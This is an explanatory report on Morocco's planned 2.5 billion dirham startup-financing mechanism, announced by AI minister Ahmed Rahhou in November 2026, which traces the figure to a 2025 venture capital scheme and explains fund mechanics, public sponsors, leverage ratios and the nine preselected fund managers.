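# Morocco's planned 2.5 billion dirham ($256 million) fund for AI startups

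## What Morocco announced in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Morocco's minister for artificial intelligence, Ahmed Rahhou, told the House of Representatives, the lower chamber of parliament, that the government would speed up a mechanism for financing startups, with the aim of mobilising 2.5 billion dirhams (about $256 million). Mobilising money means bringing in investment from any source, public or private, so the target is not a government budget of that size. The press reported the statement as a $256 million AI fund. It may not be a new fund, because Morocco had agreed a general startup scheme of the same size a year earlier.

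### The minister and his answer

Rahhou had been minister for a month, having taken office on 16 October 2026 at a palace ceremony in Rabat led by King Mohammed VI (Le360, 2026). He joined a new government under Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, which some English reports wrongly call a cabinet reshuffle. His Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Transformation and Administrative Reform continues the digital ministry that Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a computer scientist, had run since October 2024, but adds AI to the title. Rahhou trained as an engineer in Paris but spent most of his career in business and finance. He ran the company Lesieur Cristal from 2003 to 2009 and then CIH Bank, a fragile lender that he rebuilt around digital services. He became ambassador to the European Union in 2019 and head of Morocco's competition authority in 2021. The business daily L'Economiste, quoted in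 Le360's *L'intelligence artificielle et le numérique au cœur de la refonte de l'État*, attributed his appointment to his technocratic expertise.

On 16 November, Rahhou answered three questions from deputies about the development of AI. The longest direct quotations are in Hespress' *المغرب يستعد لتحولات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الوظائف والإدارة العمومية* (2026), an Arabic report from that evening. He began by saying the ministry would speed up work on priorities that were already clear, following the national AI roadmap (AI Made in Morocco) and the broader digital strategy (Maroc Digital 2030). Late in the answer, he promised to "speed up activation of the startup-financing mechanism" (in translation), with the aim of mobilising the 2.5 billion dirhams.

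French accounts agree. Le360 (2026) reports that the ministry plans to accelerate the activation of a mechanism, with the 2.5 billion as an objective, and L'Economiste, as summarised by Le360, wrote of a mechanism "intended to mobilise" the sum. The English-language report by iAfrica, a news site, instead opens with a plan to "create" a 2.5 billion dirham fund. Its next paragraph says the government will accelerate the fund's implementation, which seems inconsistent with a fund that does not exist yet. Other outlets were more careful in the text than in the headline. The headline of Alyaoum24's *الحكومة تكشف عن خطة بـ2.5 مليار درهم لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي بالمغرب* (2026) describes a 2.5 billion dirham plan to develop AI, while the article itself refers to mobilising the sum to finance startups. Naim (2026), in *Morocco Plans AI Push to Transform Public Services, Support Businesses*, wrote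 simply of "startup funding".

So there are two discrepancies: "create" against "speed up", and "AI startups" against "startups".

On the first point, the Moroccan wording deserves more weight, partly because it is closer to what Rahhou said. He also used the phrase about speeding up activation for the Jazari institutes, a network of AI research and training centres that Morocco had launched in July 2025, so it was a phrase he used for things already under way. Two months before he spoke, under the previous government, Daoudi (2026) had reported in *Morocco Mobilizes MAD 2.5 Billion to Finance Digital Startups* a financing mechanism for digital startups, also worth 2.5 billion dirhams.

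Rahhou could also have meant a plan that existed only on paper, since a government can "activate" one of those too. When Seghrouchni presented AI Made in Morocco in January 2026, the strategy included planned funding mechanisms for startups and venture capital, according to iAfrica's *Morocco Launches 'AI Made in Morocco' Strategy Targeting $10B GDP Boost*. Rahhou may have been referring to one of these, but this is less likely because the two sums match.

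As for "AI startups", the context explains how the letters got in. A minister for AI was answering questions about AI, and he had just said that Morocco would build a national system of research, innovation and investment in AI. Le360 sets out his plans for that system along four lines:

- research, where four parts of the Jazari network should open soon;
- data, language models, cloud services and computing power;
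- private investment;
- responsible use, with guides for public bodies and stronger protection of personal data.

The line on private investment covers both the startup mechanism and a different aim, getting ordinary Moroccan firms, especially small ones, to adopt AI tools. It is reasonable to conclude that the ministry hopes AI companies will get some of the money. Rahhou is not quoted as saying that the money is only for them, so that would be an inference.

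### The targets for 2030

The roadmap behind these plans has three main targets for 2030: to add 100 billion dirhams (about $10 billion) to Morocco's gross domestic product through AI, create 50,000 AI-related jobs, and train 200,000 graduates in AI skills. Seghrouchni gave these figures at a conference in Rabat on 12 January 2026, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The first target equals nearly 6% of Morocco's GDP at the time, which was around $170 billion.

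Seghrouchni expected most of that gain to come from data centres, cloud and fibre-optic networks, and a workforce able to use them. That explanation does not include startups. Even if the financing mechanism works perfectly, it is a small part of the government's plan for reaching its 2030 GDP target, so whether Morocco meets the target will be poor evidence of whether the startup money did any good.

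The targets, as reported, are also slightly easier to meet than they were in January. Rahhou repeated them in Paris on 3 December 2026, at a business conference called Adopt AI. According to Le Reporter, a Moroccan newspaper, the 50,000 jobs are now "direct and indirect", and the 200,000 are people trained in digital skills as well as AI.

### How venture capital works

Banks are reluctant to lend to startups that have no profits and nothing to pledge as security, so these companies sell shares instead. The buyer gains if the company grows and loses the money if it fails, and the company doesn't have to repay it. Venture capital is the business of buying these shares.

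Most investors buy startup shares through a venture capital fund, a legal entity that does little more than hold money and shares. Pension funds, banks, public institutions and rich families each promise the fund a sum. A separate company, the fund manager, employs the people who do the work. It persuades investors to commit, looks for startups, negotiates the price, often takes a seat on the startup's board, and sells the shares years later. The manager collects the promised money in instalments as it finds companies to invest in, so a fund's announced size can be large when very little of the money has reached startups.

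Fund managers earn a yearly fee and a share of the profits, traditionally 2% and 20%, though contracts vary widely. A hypothetical fund of 250 million dirhams that pays a 2% fee every year for ten years would spend 50 million on fees and have 200 million left to invest in startups. The shares it buys would have to rise 25% in value before investors got their money back. If the shares doubled in value and the fund sold them all for 400 million, investors would first recover their 250 million. The manager would take 20% of the remaining 150 million, or 30 million, and investors would end up with 370 million.

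Startups raise money in rounds. A pre-seed round pays for working out the idea, a seed round for a first product, and a Series A round for growth once customers are buying. Each round creates new shares, so earlier investors own a smaller percentage of a company that is, with luck, worth more. If a fund pays 10 million dirhams for 20% of a startup, and a later investor buys new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company, the fund's stake falls to 16%. If another firm then buys the whole startup for 300 million dirhams, the fund receives 48 million.

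That is a happy case. Many startups return nothing, and a few large successes have to pay for the rest.

A typical fund lasts about ten years. It buys most of its stakes in startups in the first half, then waits for larger companies to buy those startups or for the startups to list on a stock exchange. A fund that opened in 2027 might still be selling shares in 2037, and for most of that time the value of its holdings would be an estimate.

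A government that wants more venture capital can run a fund itself, but then officials choose the companies. To avoid this, governments usually put public money into privately managed funds. A fund of funds does this by investing in other funds and never directly in startups. The state chooses the managers, who then choose the companies. This adds a second layer of fees and gives the state less control, since it can write conditions into a manager's contract but cannot order the manager to back a particular firm.

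The word "mobilise" can also cover private money as well as public money. If a ministry puts 100 million dirhams into a fund and private investors add 150 million, the minister can truthfully say that the state has mobilised 250 million. The same headline number could describe a single fund, a fund of funds, or several separate funds added together.

### The public bodies

Rahhou's ministry sets startup policy and contributes public money to it. Tamwilcom, the state institution for credit guarantees and business finance, runs the catalytic scheme of November 2025, through which the ministry supports venture capital funds. The Mohammed VI Investment Fund (FM6I) is a state investment fund with an initial capital of 15 billion dirhams. The Caisse de Dépôt et de Gestion (CDG) is Morocco's public savings and investment institution.

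Le360's *Fonds startups*, from April 2026, shows how they work together. FM6I, working with the ministry and CDG, invited fund managers to apply, and the three interviewed the candidates together. All three are to put money into the resulting funds, which will buy shares in startups at every stage from pre-seed to Series A and beyond. The managers have to raise the rest from third-party investors, Moroccan or foreign. Tamwilcom's part includes first-loss cover, meaning the state bears a fund's losses, up to a limit, before other investors lose anything.

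### What the government had not announced

By 5 December 2026, the government had not announced a launch date, an application procedure or eligibility rules for the mechanism Rahhou described. In *Morocco has 2.5 billion DH plan for AI startups*, El Khyat (2026) warned readers of the newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune that the 2.5 billion dirhams was an amount to mobilise and did not mean that applications were open.

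How much is missing from the announcement depends on whether Rahhou meant a new AI fund or the existing scheme. iAfrica reported that nobody had named a fund manager, which is true of a new fund but misleading about the existing scheme, because FM6I, CDG and the ministry had preselected nine management companies in April. The lack of an application procedure may not be an omission either. If private managers are to invest the money, startups will pitch to them and may never have to apply to the government. The lack of eligibility rules is a clearer omission, because a fund for AI companies needs some test of what an AI company is, and Rahhou offered none.

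His other appearances that autumn did not fill the gaps. On 10 November, six days before the session, he presented his ministry's draft budget to a committee of the House. Alyaoum24's *وزير الذكاء الاصطناعي يعلن إطلاق نموذج لغوي مغربي مفتوح المصدر* (2026) describes an open-source Moroccan language model, 10,000 hours of transcribed speech in Moroccan Arabic, and AI assistants for legal questions and for entrepreneurs, but does not mention a startup fund. This is weak evidence because news reports leave things out, but one would expect a budget presentation to include a large new use of public money.

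At the start of December, Rahhou met a World Bank delegation in Rabat. The ministry's communiqué, which allAfrica's *Maroc* carried, covers data centres, cloud services, cybersecurity and skills, but again does not mention the fund. Two days later, in Paris, he described what Morocco could offer foreign technology companies, including computing capacity, energy, research and startups. He named Oracle and Nokia among the firms already active in the country and the French AI company Mistral among Morocco's partners. Le Reporter's account of the speech does not mention the 2.5 billion dirhams.

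## Where the 2.5 billion dirhams would come from

The 2.5 billion dirham figure was almost a year old when Rahhou gave it to parliament. It dates from 21 November 2025, when the digital ministry, FM6I, CDG and Tamwilcom signed the agreement that created the catalytic scheme. It is roughly the total that private managers hope to raise for nine funds, partly from the Moroccan state and partly from investors they have yet to find.

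### The same figure for a year

At the signing in Rabat, the partners already had a first list of nine fund managers. The managers planned to invest nearly 2.5 billion dirhams in Moroccan startups through their funds, according to the business magazine Challenge (2025). That total included contributions from the ministry, FM6I and CDG, as well as third-party money.

In April 2026 the partners announced the nine managers again, at the Gitex Africa technology fair in Marrakech. The joint statement reported by Le360 put the funds' combined target size at nearly 2.5 billion dirhams. A fund's size is more than the amount it can invest, because the managers' fees come out of it. If fees were 2% a year for ten years, funds that raised 2.5 billion would have 2 billion to invest, and they would have to raise more than 3.1 billion to invest 2.5 billion.

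Nobody in the government seems to have worried about the difference. Seghrouchni, the minister at the time, told Challenge that the goal was to invest about 2.5 billion dirhams in startups. At a meeting with startup founders just before the fair, she promised to catalyse "more than 2 billion", according to Le Reporter's *GITEX Africa*. She was probably rounding the figure rather than deducting the fees.

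Decree 2.26.576 of 3 August 2026 then gave the scheme legal authority to invest 347 million dirhams over three years in venture capital funds. The ministry publicised the decree in September and again said that the nine managers' funds should mobilise nearly 2.5 billion dirhams, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Startups* (2026) reported. Rahhou cited the same total in parliament two months later.

Changing exchange rates make the dollar figures harder to compare. *Inside Morocco's $140 million funding to scale startups under digital 2030* (Ajayi, 2025) converted a budget of 1.3 billion dirhams at about 9.3 dirhams to the dollar. At that rate, 2.5 billion dirhams is $269 million. Daoudi reported the 2.5 billion as $260 million in September 2026, at about 9.6 to the dollar, and iAfrica reported it as $256 million in November, at about 9.8. The $13 million difference between the highest and lowest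 figures comes entirely from the exchange rate.

### Whether the "AI fund" is new

The matching sum is good evidence that Rahhou was talking about the catalytic scheme. The scheme's 2.5 billion dirham total came from adding up the plans of nine particular funds, so a separate AI fund is less likely to match it by coincidence than if the government had simply picked a round number.

The institutions match too. Tamwilcom was still carrying out startup policy for the renamed ministry in November 2026, according to Le Site Info's *TAMWILCOM distinguée aux Startup Ecosystem Stars Awards 2026* (2026).

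The promise to "speed up activation" would also make sense if the money came from the catalytic scheme. By the autumn of 2026 that scheme had an agreement, a decree and nine preselected managers, but the government did not plan to sign contracts with the managers until 2027. If the AI fund were separate, Morocco would be trying to mobilise 5 billion dirhams for startups, twice as much as before, and the minister would probably have mentioned that.

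There are three reasons to doubt that the money would come from the 2025 agreement. iAfrica reported a new fund with no named manager. El Khyat also placed the mechanism within AI Made in Morocco, whereas the 2025 agreement belongs to Maroc Digital 2030, the older and broader strategy. Finally, the partners say the startup funds will cover financial technology, farming, education, health and climate, followed by "etc.", without mentioning AI.

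Morocco's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official body that advises the government and parliament, had also recommended a dedicated AI fund, in an opinion it adopted unanimously in June 2024 and released in January 2025. CESE's *Quels usages et quelles perspectives de développement de l’intelligence artificielle au Maroc* (2024) calls for a public-private investment fund for AI and advanced digital technologies, offering grants, seed money and venture capital. The council's reason was that AI startups struggled to get finance because the eligibility rules often did not suit them. A minister for AI may have decided to take the council's advice.

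These objections are weaker than they first appear. The strategy label proves little, because Seghrouchni had already mixed the two strategies in April, when she presented the catalytic scheme as a result of Maroc Digital 2030 "articulated with" AI Made in Morocco. A reporter who took the speech for a new plan would naturally find no manager named for it. The council's fund would give grants and be dedicated to AI, and no account of Rahhou's speech describes such a fund.

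The "AI fund" is therefore very probably the catalytic scheme. This is an inference, since neither Rahhou nor his ministry has publicly said the two are the same.

The money could also be existing funding with a partly new purpose. The managers have not signed their contracts, so the ministry could still ask them to favour AI companies, perhaps by reserving part of each fund. Rahhou has not announced such a condition, but it would explain why he brought up a general startup scheme in an answer about AI.

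If the inference is right, the November speech added no money. What Rahhou offered was speed.

### Who is supposed to pay

The partners have named four sources for the 2.5 billion dirhams and have published an amount for only one of them, the ministry. If the ministry puts in 347 million, the other 2,153 million, or 86% of the total, has to come from FM6I, CDG and third-party investors in unknown proportions. (The September reports also list the finance ministry as a party to the agreement, which the reports of the signing do not, but nobody has attributed a separate contribution to it.)

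FM6I could afford a large share. By the end of 2025 it had committed 7.2 billion dirhams of its own money, according to allAfrica, just under half of its initial capital. CDG has said how it wants to invest but not how much. Its director general, Khalid Safir, said at the signing that it was moving towards investing through funds run by private Moroccan and foreign managers, in what he called an "open architecture".

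FM6I and CDG may not have given amounts because they don't have final figures. An investor in a venture fund usually negotiates its commitment with the manager once it knows the fund's terms and who else is investing, and none of the nine funds has a signed contract. Either way, nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the 2.5 billion dirhams is close to certain.

The money from third parties is the least certain part, because they have not yet agreed to provide any. The partners have said they will judge the preselected managers partly on their ability to raise this money.

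### The ministry's 450, 400 and 347 million

Even the one published contribution comes in three sizes.

The largest, 450 million dirhams, comes from a speech that Seghrouchni gave at a business forum in Casablanca. Born2Invest's *Morocco Allocates 1.3 Billion Dirhams to Boost Startup Ecosystem Under Digital 2030* (2025), a translation of an article in the Moroccan daily Les Eco, breaks down the startup budget as follows:

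- 750 million for venture building, meaning help for founders before they are ready for investors;
- 450 million for venture capital;
- 70 million for Technopark, a network of business centres for young technology companies.

The 450 million for venture capital was probably a real planning figure, or a heading that covered something besides this scheme, rather than a translator's slip for 400 million. The three parts add up to 1,270 million, which rounds to the 1.3 billion that the minister announced. With 400 million for venture capital, they would add up to 1,220 million, and she would more naturally have said 1.2 billion.

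The ministry's commitment is usually put at 400 million dirhams. Seghrouchni gave that amount at the signing in November 2025, as Le7tv's *Rabat* reported, and again in April 2026. The government repeated it in October in its note on the 2027 budget.

The decree with its 347 million was already two months old when the October note gave the figure as 400 million. If 347 million had replaced 400 million, the note should have used the lower number. The 400 million is probably everything the ministry has earmarked for the scheme, and the 347 million the part that the decree allows Tamwilcom to invest in funds over three years, or about 116 million a year on average. The remaining 53 million could be for loss cover, running costs or a later year. The accounts of the decree do not explain the gap, so this is a guess.

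The gap between the highest and lowest figures is 103 million dirhams, or 4% of 2.5 billion, so it hardly affects the total. The ministry kept the total at "nearly 2.5 billion" whichever figure it was using for its own share, as one would expect if the total came from the managers' plans and not from a calculation that started with the public money.

### Seven dirhams for one

La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the expected total is more than seven times the ministry's 347 million (2,500 divided by 347 is about 7.2). The ratio is 6.25 if the starting point is 400 million, and about 5.6 if it is 450 million.

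The 7.2 includes the ministry's own dirham, so the ministry expects about 6.2 dirhams from other sources for each one it contributes. Those sources include FM6I and CDG, which are public institutions, and a dirham from CDG raises the ratio as much as one from a private bank. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much private money each public dirham will attract.

The amount of private money the plan requires depends on the two unpublished contributions. The table uses three invented values for them and assumes that the ministry contributes 347 million dirhams of a 2,500 million total.

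| FM6I and CDG together (assumed, million dirhams) | All sponsors' money (million dirhams) | Third-party money needed (million dirhams) | Third-party dirhams per sponsor dirham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 597 | 1,903 | 3.2 |
| 750 | 1,097 | 1,403 | 1.3 |
| 1,250 | 1,597 | 903 | 0.6 |

The ministry could truthfully advertise a ratio of 7.2 in every row, even though private investors would fund most of the plan in the first row and the Moroccan state would fund most of it in the last.

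The third column can also include public money. A third party is anyone other than the Moroccan sponsors, and development banks owned by foreign governments often invest in African venture funds. If such banks supplied much of the third-party money, the funds could reach their full size even if few private investors thought Moroccan startups were worth the risk.

For comparison, FM6I's private equity business mobilised 18.7 billion dirhams, of which 14.4 billion came from third parties, according to its first impact report, which covers 2025. The other 4.3 billion came from FM6I itself, so third parties contributed about 3.3 dirhams for each of FM6I's. FM6I reports a multiple of 4.3, which is the total divided by its own contribution.

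This is close to the first row of the table, so the hopeful version of the plan is plausible. But private equity funds mostly buy shares in established companies, which have sales and accounts that an investor can examine. Startups have less of a record and fail more often. The state's promise to bear some of the losses should help, but it is hard to say how much until investors have seen the terms.

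The comparison is also weak because FM6I counts every other investor as a third party, and the ministry calculates its ratio the same way. If FM6I put 500 million dirhams into the startup funds and they reached their 2.5 billion, FM6I could report a multiple of 5 and the ministry a multiple of 7.2, each counting the other's money among the sums it had mobilised. Both would be correct, but adding the two results would count every private dirham twice.

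Neither ratio measures cause and effect. An investor's money counts as mobilised even if that investor would have backed a Moroccan venture fund without state help. Measuring what the public money achieved would require knowing which investors would otherwise have stayed away.

Mobilised money can also take a long time to reach companies. By the end of 2025, FM6I had put money into seven funds, which had together invested in 11 companies.

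### What the 2026 and 2027 budgets contain

A new public fund would normally appear in the budget. In October 2026, the government published its plans for 2027 in a note presenting the budget bill. Le360's *PLF 2027* summarises the note's digital section, which contains the existing scheme rather than a new fund.

The government lists nearly 1.2 billion dirhams "mobilised" for startups among its results for 2026. This consists entirely of the ministry's own allocations, with 758 million for venture building and 400 million for venture capital. Only the 400 million for venture capital counts towards the 2.5 billion target, and the managers had not yet signed for any of it.

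The government plans to sign contracts with the preselected managers and launch funds covering the seed and Series A stages in 2027. On that timetable, no startup can have received money from these funds in 2026. Tamwilcom suggested more progress in September, when it said that the deployment of the ministry's venture capital offer was under way. Le Site Info's *Fonds Innov Invest* (2026) reported the statement from a ceremony for Innov Invest, a separate, earlier programme that Tamwilcom ran for the finance ministry. The two accounts are compatible if "deployment" includes the administrative work done before the funds launch.

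The note's AI section covers a framework for trustworthy AI, language models for Moroccan Arabic and Amazigh, the first Jazari institutes, and a programme that would use AI to spot children at risk of dropping out of school. It includes no investment fund for AI startups. This omission is only moderate evidence that Rahhou meant the existing scheme, since he took office in the same month and any plan of his own might have come too late to be included.

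The note is also only a summary of policy. It gives the 400 million as the size of the venture capital offer but does not divide it between the 2026 and 2027 budgets, so it does not show how much the ministry can pay out in either year.

### The World Bank's $250 million

Foreign money may be helping to pay for the ministry's share. The World Bank (2026) announced on 12 June 2026 that its board had approved $250 million for a Morocco Digital Transformation Acceleration Program, which supports Maroc Digital 2030 and has targets for 2031. This amount is close to the $256 million of the "AI fund", but the two have little in common. The Bank's money is for online public services, a digital wallet for official documents, cloud systems for government offices, AI research centres, jobs in outsourcing, training, and finance for startups.

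The Bank also expects the programme to mobilise close to $200 million in private capital, on top of the Bank's own money, through risk-sharing mechanisms that the government supports. This capital is meant to finance startups and help small and medium-sized firms go digital, but the Bank's announcement does not give an amount for each.

This programme may pay for the catalytic scheme, but the link is unconfirmed. The Bank wants to mobilise venture capital for startups in support of the same national strategy, and "risk-sharing" is a fair description of first-loss cover. The decree authorising the 347 million also came less than two months after the Bank's approval. But the announcement names neither the catalytic scheme nor Tamwilcom, and Morocco has other ways of sharing risk with investors and lenders, including Tamwilcom's credit guarantees.

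At November's exchange rate, $200 million is about 1.95 billion dirhams, which is close to the third-party money needed in the first row of the table, but this is probably a coincidence. Part of the $200 million is for small firms' digital projects, which the startup funds do not finance. If startups got half, their share would be just under 1 billion dirhams, which would fit the last row instead.

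Adding the World Bank's $250 million to the 2.5 billion dirhams would risk counting the same money twice. If the Bank is financing the ministry's contribution, that money is already in the total and doesn't make the startup funds any bigger. The Bank would pay first, but its finance for countries like Morocco usually takes the form of a loan, so Moroccan taxpayers would still bear the cost later.

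### The $400 million defence fund

On 18 November 2026, two days after Rahhou's speech, the royal cabinet (the king's office) announced another fund that covers AI. It said Morocco would invest $400 million in its defence industry and look for private investors to add to it. The sectors include drones, naval and land systems, cyber defence and AI, according to Arab News. The aim is to meet around 40% of Morocco's military needs by 2035.

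The defence plan is separate from the 2.5 billion dirhams and has a different purpose. It comes from the royal cabinet, not Rahhou's ministry, and Morocco says it will invest the plan's $400 million itself, whereas most of the 2.5 billion dirhams has to come from investors other than the ministry. The two are easy to confuse because the ministry is contributing 400 million dirhams to the catalytic scheme, which is about a tenth of $400 million, and because the defence plan promises some 50,000 jobs, the same number as AI Made in Morocco.

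Ali Seddiki, who heads the country's investment and export agency, said the defence plan would develop AI and aeronautics for military and civilian use. So a startup making navigation software for drones might one day raise money from both sources, though its founders would have to apply to each separately.

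## Choosing the managers who will invest the money

FM6I began looking for fund managers in April 2024, two and a half years before Rahhou became minister. By December 2026 it had shortlisted nine but signed no contracts. If the "AI fund" is the catalytic scheme, these nine firms will decide which AI startups get funding.

### From 47 applications to nine names

FM6I opened its call for expressions of interest on 15 April 2024 and gave managers until 1 July to apply. It said it would judge them on the quality of their teams, their results with similar funds and their ability to attract investors, according to Launch Base Africa's *Morocco’s $4.1 Billion Mohammed VI Investment Fund Seeks Fund Managers* (2024). The startups they backed had to have an innovative technology or business model. The startups didn't have to be Moroccan, as long as they had substantial economic or social ties to the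 country.

These criteria did not include AI expertise. That is understandable, since the government did not present AI Made in Morocco until 21 months later, but it means the sponsors did not set out to find managers who could judge AI companies.

The call drew 47 applications for what was then a $150 million programme, according to Launch Base Africa's *Over 30 Foreign VCs Want to Run Morocco’s $150M Startup Fund*. Twelve came from Moroccan firms, 33 from foreign ones and two from mixed consortia. The North Africa Post's *Mohammed VI Investment Fund selects 14 management firms to boost startup investment* gives the same breakdown but wrongly reports 14 firms as the outcome of this call. Those firms belong to FM6I's separate private equity programme.

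The ministry, FM6I and CDG set aside applications that did not meet the specifications, assessed the others and then held hearings. Moroccan and foreign experts in choosing fund managers helped them, according to Le360. The partners announced that they had preselected nine firms in November 2025, almost 17 months after the deadline, and published the names on FM6I's website the following April. Launch Base Africa's *Meet the 9 VCs* (2026) lists them, and they fit the official count of three national managers, five international ones and one mixed consortium:

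- national: Outlierz Africa, Emerging Tech Ventures (EmTech) and Kalys Ventures Partners;
- international: 500 Startups (now 500 Global) and Plug and Play from the United States, Middle East Venture Partners, Sawari Ventures from Egypt, and the French firm Ring;
- mixed: Sienna Venture Capital with AlphaVest Capital.

This sorting is partly an inference, because Launch Base Africa puts the Moroccan firms and the consortium in one group.

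A quarter of the Moroccan applicants got through, compared with about one in seven of the foreign firms, but foreign managers still took most of the places.

Challenge gives the split by stage: three pre-seed funds, two seed funds and four for Series A and later. The idea is that a startup that outgrows one fund can go to the next. The weak point is seed, where the loss of one manager would leave a single fund between the pre-seed and Series A groups. (The number of funds doesn't show how much money each stage will get, since pre-seed funds buy small stakes and can be much smaller.)

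### From preselection to a first investment

The nine startup managers are only preselected and still have to raise money from other investors. When FM6I named the 14 managers in its private equity programme in July 2025, they had already raised about three-quarters of their funds' total from other investors, according to Le Site Info's *Le FM6I désigne 14 sociétés de gestion pour booster l’investissement*.

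Before signing a contract with a manager, a fund's sponsors normally carry out due diligence by checking the manager's past results, talking to founders and investors who have dealt with the firm, and looking into the people who would run the fund. They also negotiate the fund's terms, including the fees, the share of the money that must go to local companies, and what happens if a key partner leaves. For the Moroccan fund, this is probably the last good chance to ask for AI expertise, because a signed contract is hard to change.

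Meanwhile, the manager looks for third-party investors. Launch Base Africa reported in April that the nine must show they can raise this money before the state releases its own. This can cause a deadlock, because a bank may not want to commit until the state has signed. The usual solution is a conditional commitment, in which FM6I, for example, would promise a sum that becomes binding once the manager has raised a certain amount elsewhere. Investors also need to know the terms of the first-loss cover, since they can't value protection whose limits are unknown.

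Venture capital funds in Morocco usually take the legal form of an *organisme de placement collectif en capital*, a collective investment vehicle that invests in unlisted companies. The capital markets authority, the AMMC, licenses the management company and approves the fund's rules, so a foreign manager has to set up a licensed Moroccan company or work with one. In the private equity programme, all the funds are legally based in Morocco, some in partnership with foreign funds, and the foreign managers are setting up local teams.

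Some foreign investors used to be put off by funds registered in Morocco, as they often prefer places such as Luxembourg or Mauritius, where they know the rules. In an analysis that allAfrica summarised in October 2026, the World Bank credits a reform of Morocco's private equity rules with changing this. After the reform, a Moroccan fund attracted two development investors for the first time: the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which is the World Bank's private-sector arm, and Proparco, its French counterpart.

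The first closing comes next, when enough investors have signed binding commitments for the fund to start work. The manager can then make capital calls, which are requests for instalments of the promised money. Other investors can join at later closings.

Suppose a fund aims to raise 280 million dirhams, roughly the average for the nine, and holds its first closing with 150 million committed. The manager then calls 10% of the commitments, or 15 million. A bank that committed 20 million pays in 2 million and still owes 18 million. If the yearly fee is 2% of commitments, or 3 million, the fund has 12 million left for startups, enough for three stakes of 4 million each. The press would report the fund's size as 150 million dirhams, or perhaps 280 million, although investors have paid in only 15 million.

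Later closings can take years. The Abu Dhabi firm Iliad Partners held its first closing in December 2024, a second in September 2025 and its final one in November 2026. It raised $33.4 million, short of its original target of $50 million, according to The National's *ADGM's Iliad Partners closes start-up fund with more backing from Greek entities* (2026). If the nine Moroccan funds fell short by the same proportion, they would raise about 1.7 billion dirhams instead of 2.5 billion.

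A manager can invest while it is still raising money. Catalyst Fund, which backs African startups that help people adapt to climate change, had $9 million at its first closing in 2023. By July 2026 it had $30 million and 28 startups in its portfolio, according to TechCabal's *Catalyst Fund nears $40 million target with second close* (2026). So the date of a fund's first closing matters more to founders than the date it reaches its target.

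### How far the nine had got by December 2026

Officially, all nine were still only preselected. La Nouvelle Tribune described them that way in September, and so did FM6I's impact report in November, according to allAfrica. The contracts are due in 2027.

EmTech seems to be the furthest along. It is seeking $60 million (about 600 million dirhams) for its second fund, EmTech II, and could raise up to $80 million. *Proparco invests in Moroccan venture capital fund*, a notice from the African private capital association AVCA, reports that Proparco has become a cornerstone investor, whose early commitment should encourage others. The IFC proposed to add up to $4 million, according to WeeTracker's *IFC Proposes Investment in Moroccan EmergingTech Ventures Fund II*. EmTech wanted $40 million for its first closing but had not publicly announced that closing by 5 December 2026.

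According to GITEX Africa, the technology fair, the IFC and Proparco signed a memorandum to invest $40 million in the fund, which is hard to reconcile with the IFC's own proposal. If both were right, Proparco would have to supply $36 million, or 60% of the fund's total target, to a manager whose previous fund was worth $22 million. The fair's organisers probably mistook the first-closing target for a commitment from the two institutions.

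Outlierz announced a fund in November 2026 with Mediterrania Capital Partners, a private equity firm that manages about €1.2 billion. The fund, MC Outlierz Ventures Fund I, is planned at €50 million and will back companies that sell AI products to other businesses. iAfrica's *Mediterrania Capital Enters Venture With $55m Fund for African AI Startups* reported that the two firms did not disclose how much they had raised, so the fund may not have reached a closing when it was announced.

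For the other seven, preselection was the last publicly reported step. They may well have been negotiating in private.

It is also unclear whether the EmTech and Outlierz funds are the ones the state plans to support. If they are, they account for more than 1.1 billion of the 2.5 billion dirhams, and not all of that will go to Morocco. EmTech II also covers Tunisia, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, while the Outlierz fund covers all of Africa and its diaspora. To keep the promise of 2.5 billion dirhams for Moroccan startups, the sponsors could count only the Moroccan part of each fund or ask the managers to set up separate Moroccan vehicles.

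### Generalist or specialist managers

The partners expect the startup funds to cover a wide range of sectors, from finance to farming. Tarik Haddi chairs the management board of Azur Innovation Fund, a Casablanca venture capital fund that is not among the nine. He thinks generalist teams are the wrong choice as technologies become more complex. In an interview with the Moroccan news agency MAP, carried by allAfrica, he said they lack the tools and expertise to judge risks and markets in such different sectors. He wants specialist funds for finance, green technology, farming and advanced manufacturing.

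Many AI startups build their product on a model that they rent from a larger company. An investor has to work out whether a competitor could rent the same model and copy the product in a month, whether the startup has the right to use its data, and whether each new customer brings in more money than the computing needed to serve them costs. An impressive demonstration can leave all three questions unanswered. An investor who can't ask them may overpay for a weak company, or turn down a good one because it looks like all the others.

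A specialist AI fund would have trouble finding enough companies. Morocco had six disclosed startup deals in the first two months of 2026, according to Launch Base Africa, or about 36 a year at that pace. If a quarter of them involved AI companies (a hypothetical share), there would be nine a year. A fund that wanted 20 companies in five years would need four a year, nearly half of the country's AI deals across all stages and levels of quality. The scheme should increase the number of deals if it works, but managers have to raise money based on the current number.

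Specialist funds elsewhere have coped by investing in more countries or sectors. Catalyst Fund found its 28 climate startups in ten countries. Nclude began in Egypt in 2022 as a financial technology fund, but by the time it closed at $112 million in October 2026 it had also invested in property, health and AI companies, and 30% of its mandate was available for other countries, according to allAfrica's *Afrique*. Even EmTech II, a generalist fund that can invest in four countries, may struggle to find enough good companies, according to allAfrica's *Morocco*. Haddi accepts part of this argument, since he also says that innovation needs large markets to be profitable.

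His case is stronger for some fields than for AI. A fund that invests only in farming technology can get to know the buyers, the seasons and the subsidies. But companies sell AI to farms, banks and hospitals, so a team of AI engineers could fully understand a startup's model and still not know whether a hospital would buy it.

A small market probably calls for generalist funds with some in-house AI expertise. A manager could hire a technical partner or pay outside engineers to examine a startup before a deal, although it would still need someone who could spot the engineers' mistakes. Several small specialist teams could also share one legal structure. The Italian manager NVM Ventures does this with compartments, which give each team its own investment strategy but shared compliance and risk arrangements, according to Tech.eu's *Nevermind VC launches with €23.6M first close to back dual-use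 deeptech startups* (2026).

The Outlierz fund is a fourth possibility. It specialises in AI, and Outlierz has made the clearest public commitment to AI of the nine managers. But the fund accepts companies from several industries and from many countries besides Morocco.

### Local or foreign managers

The sponsors chose a larger share of foreign managers for startups than for private equity, where nine of the 14 managers are Moroccan. The selection criteria may partly explain this, because rewarding results with similar funds favours firms from countries that have had such funds for longer. Launch Base Africa's *Morocco Activates $269M Liquidity Injection to Backstop Local VCs* describes the choice as a deliberate attempt to import expertise, and reports that the foreign managers must set up local teams.

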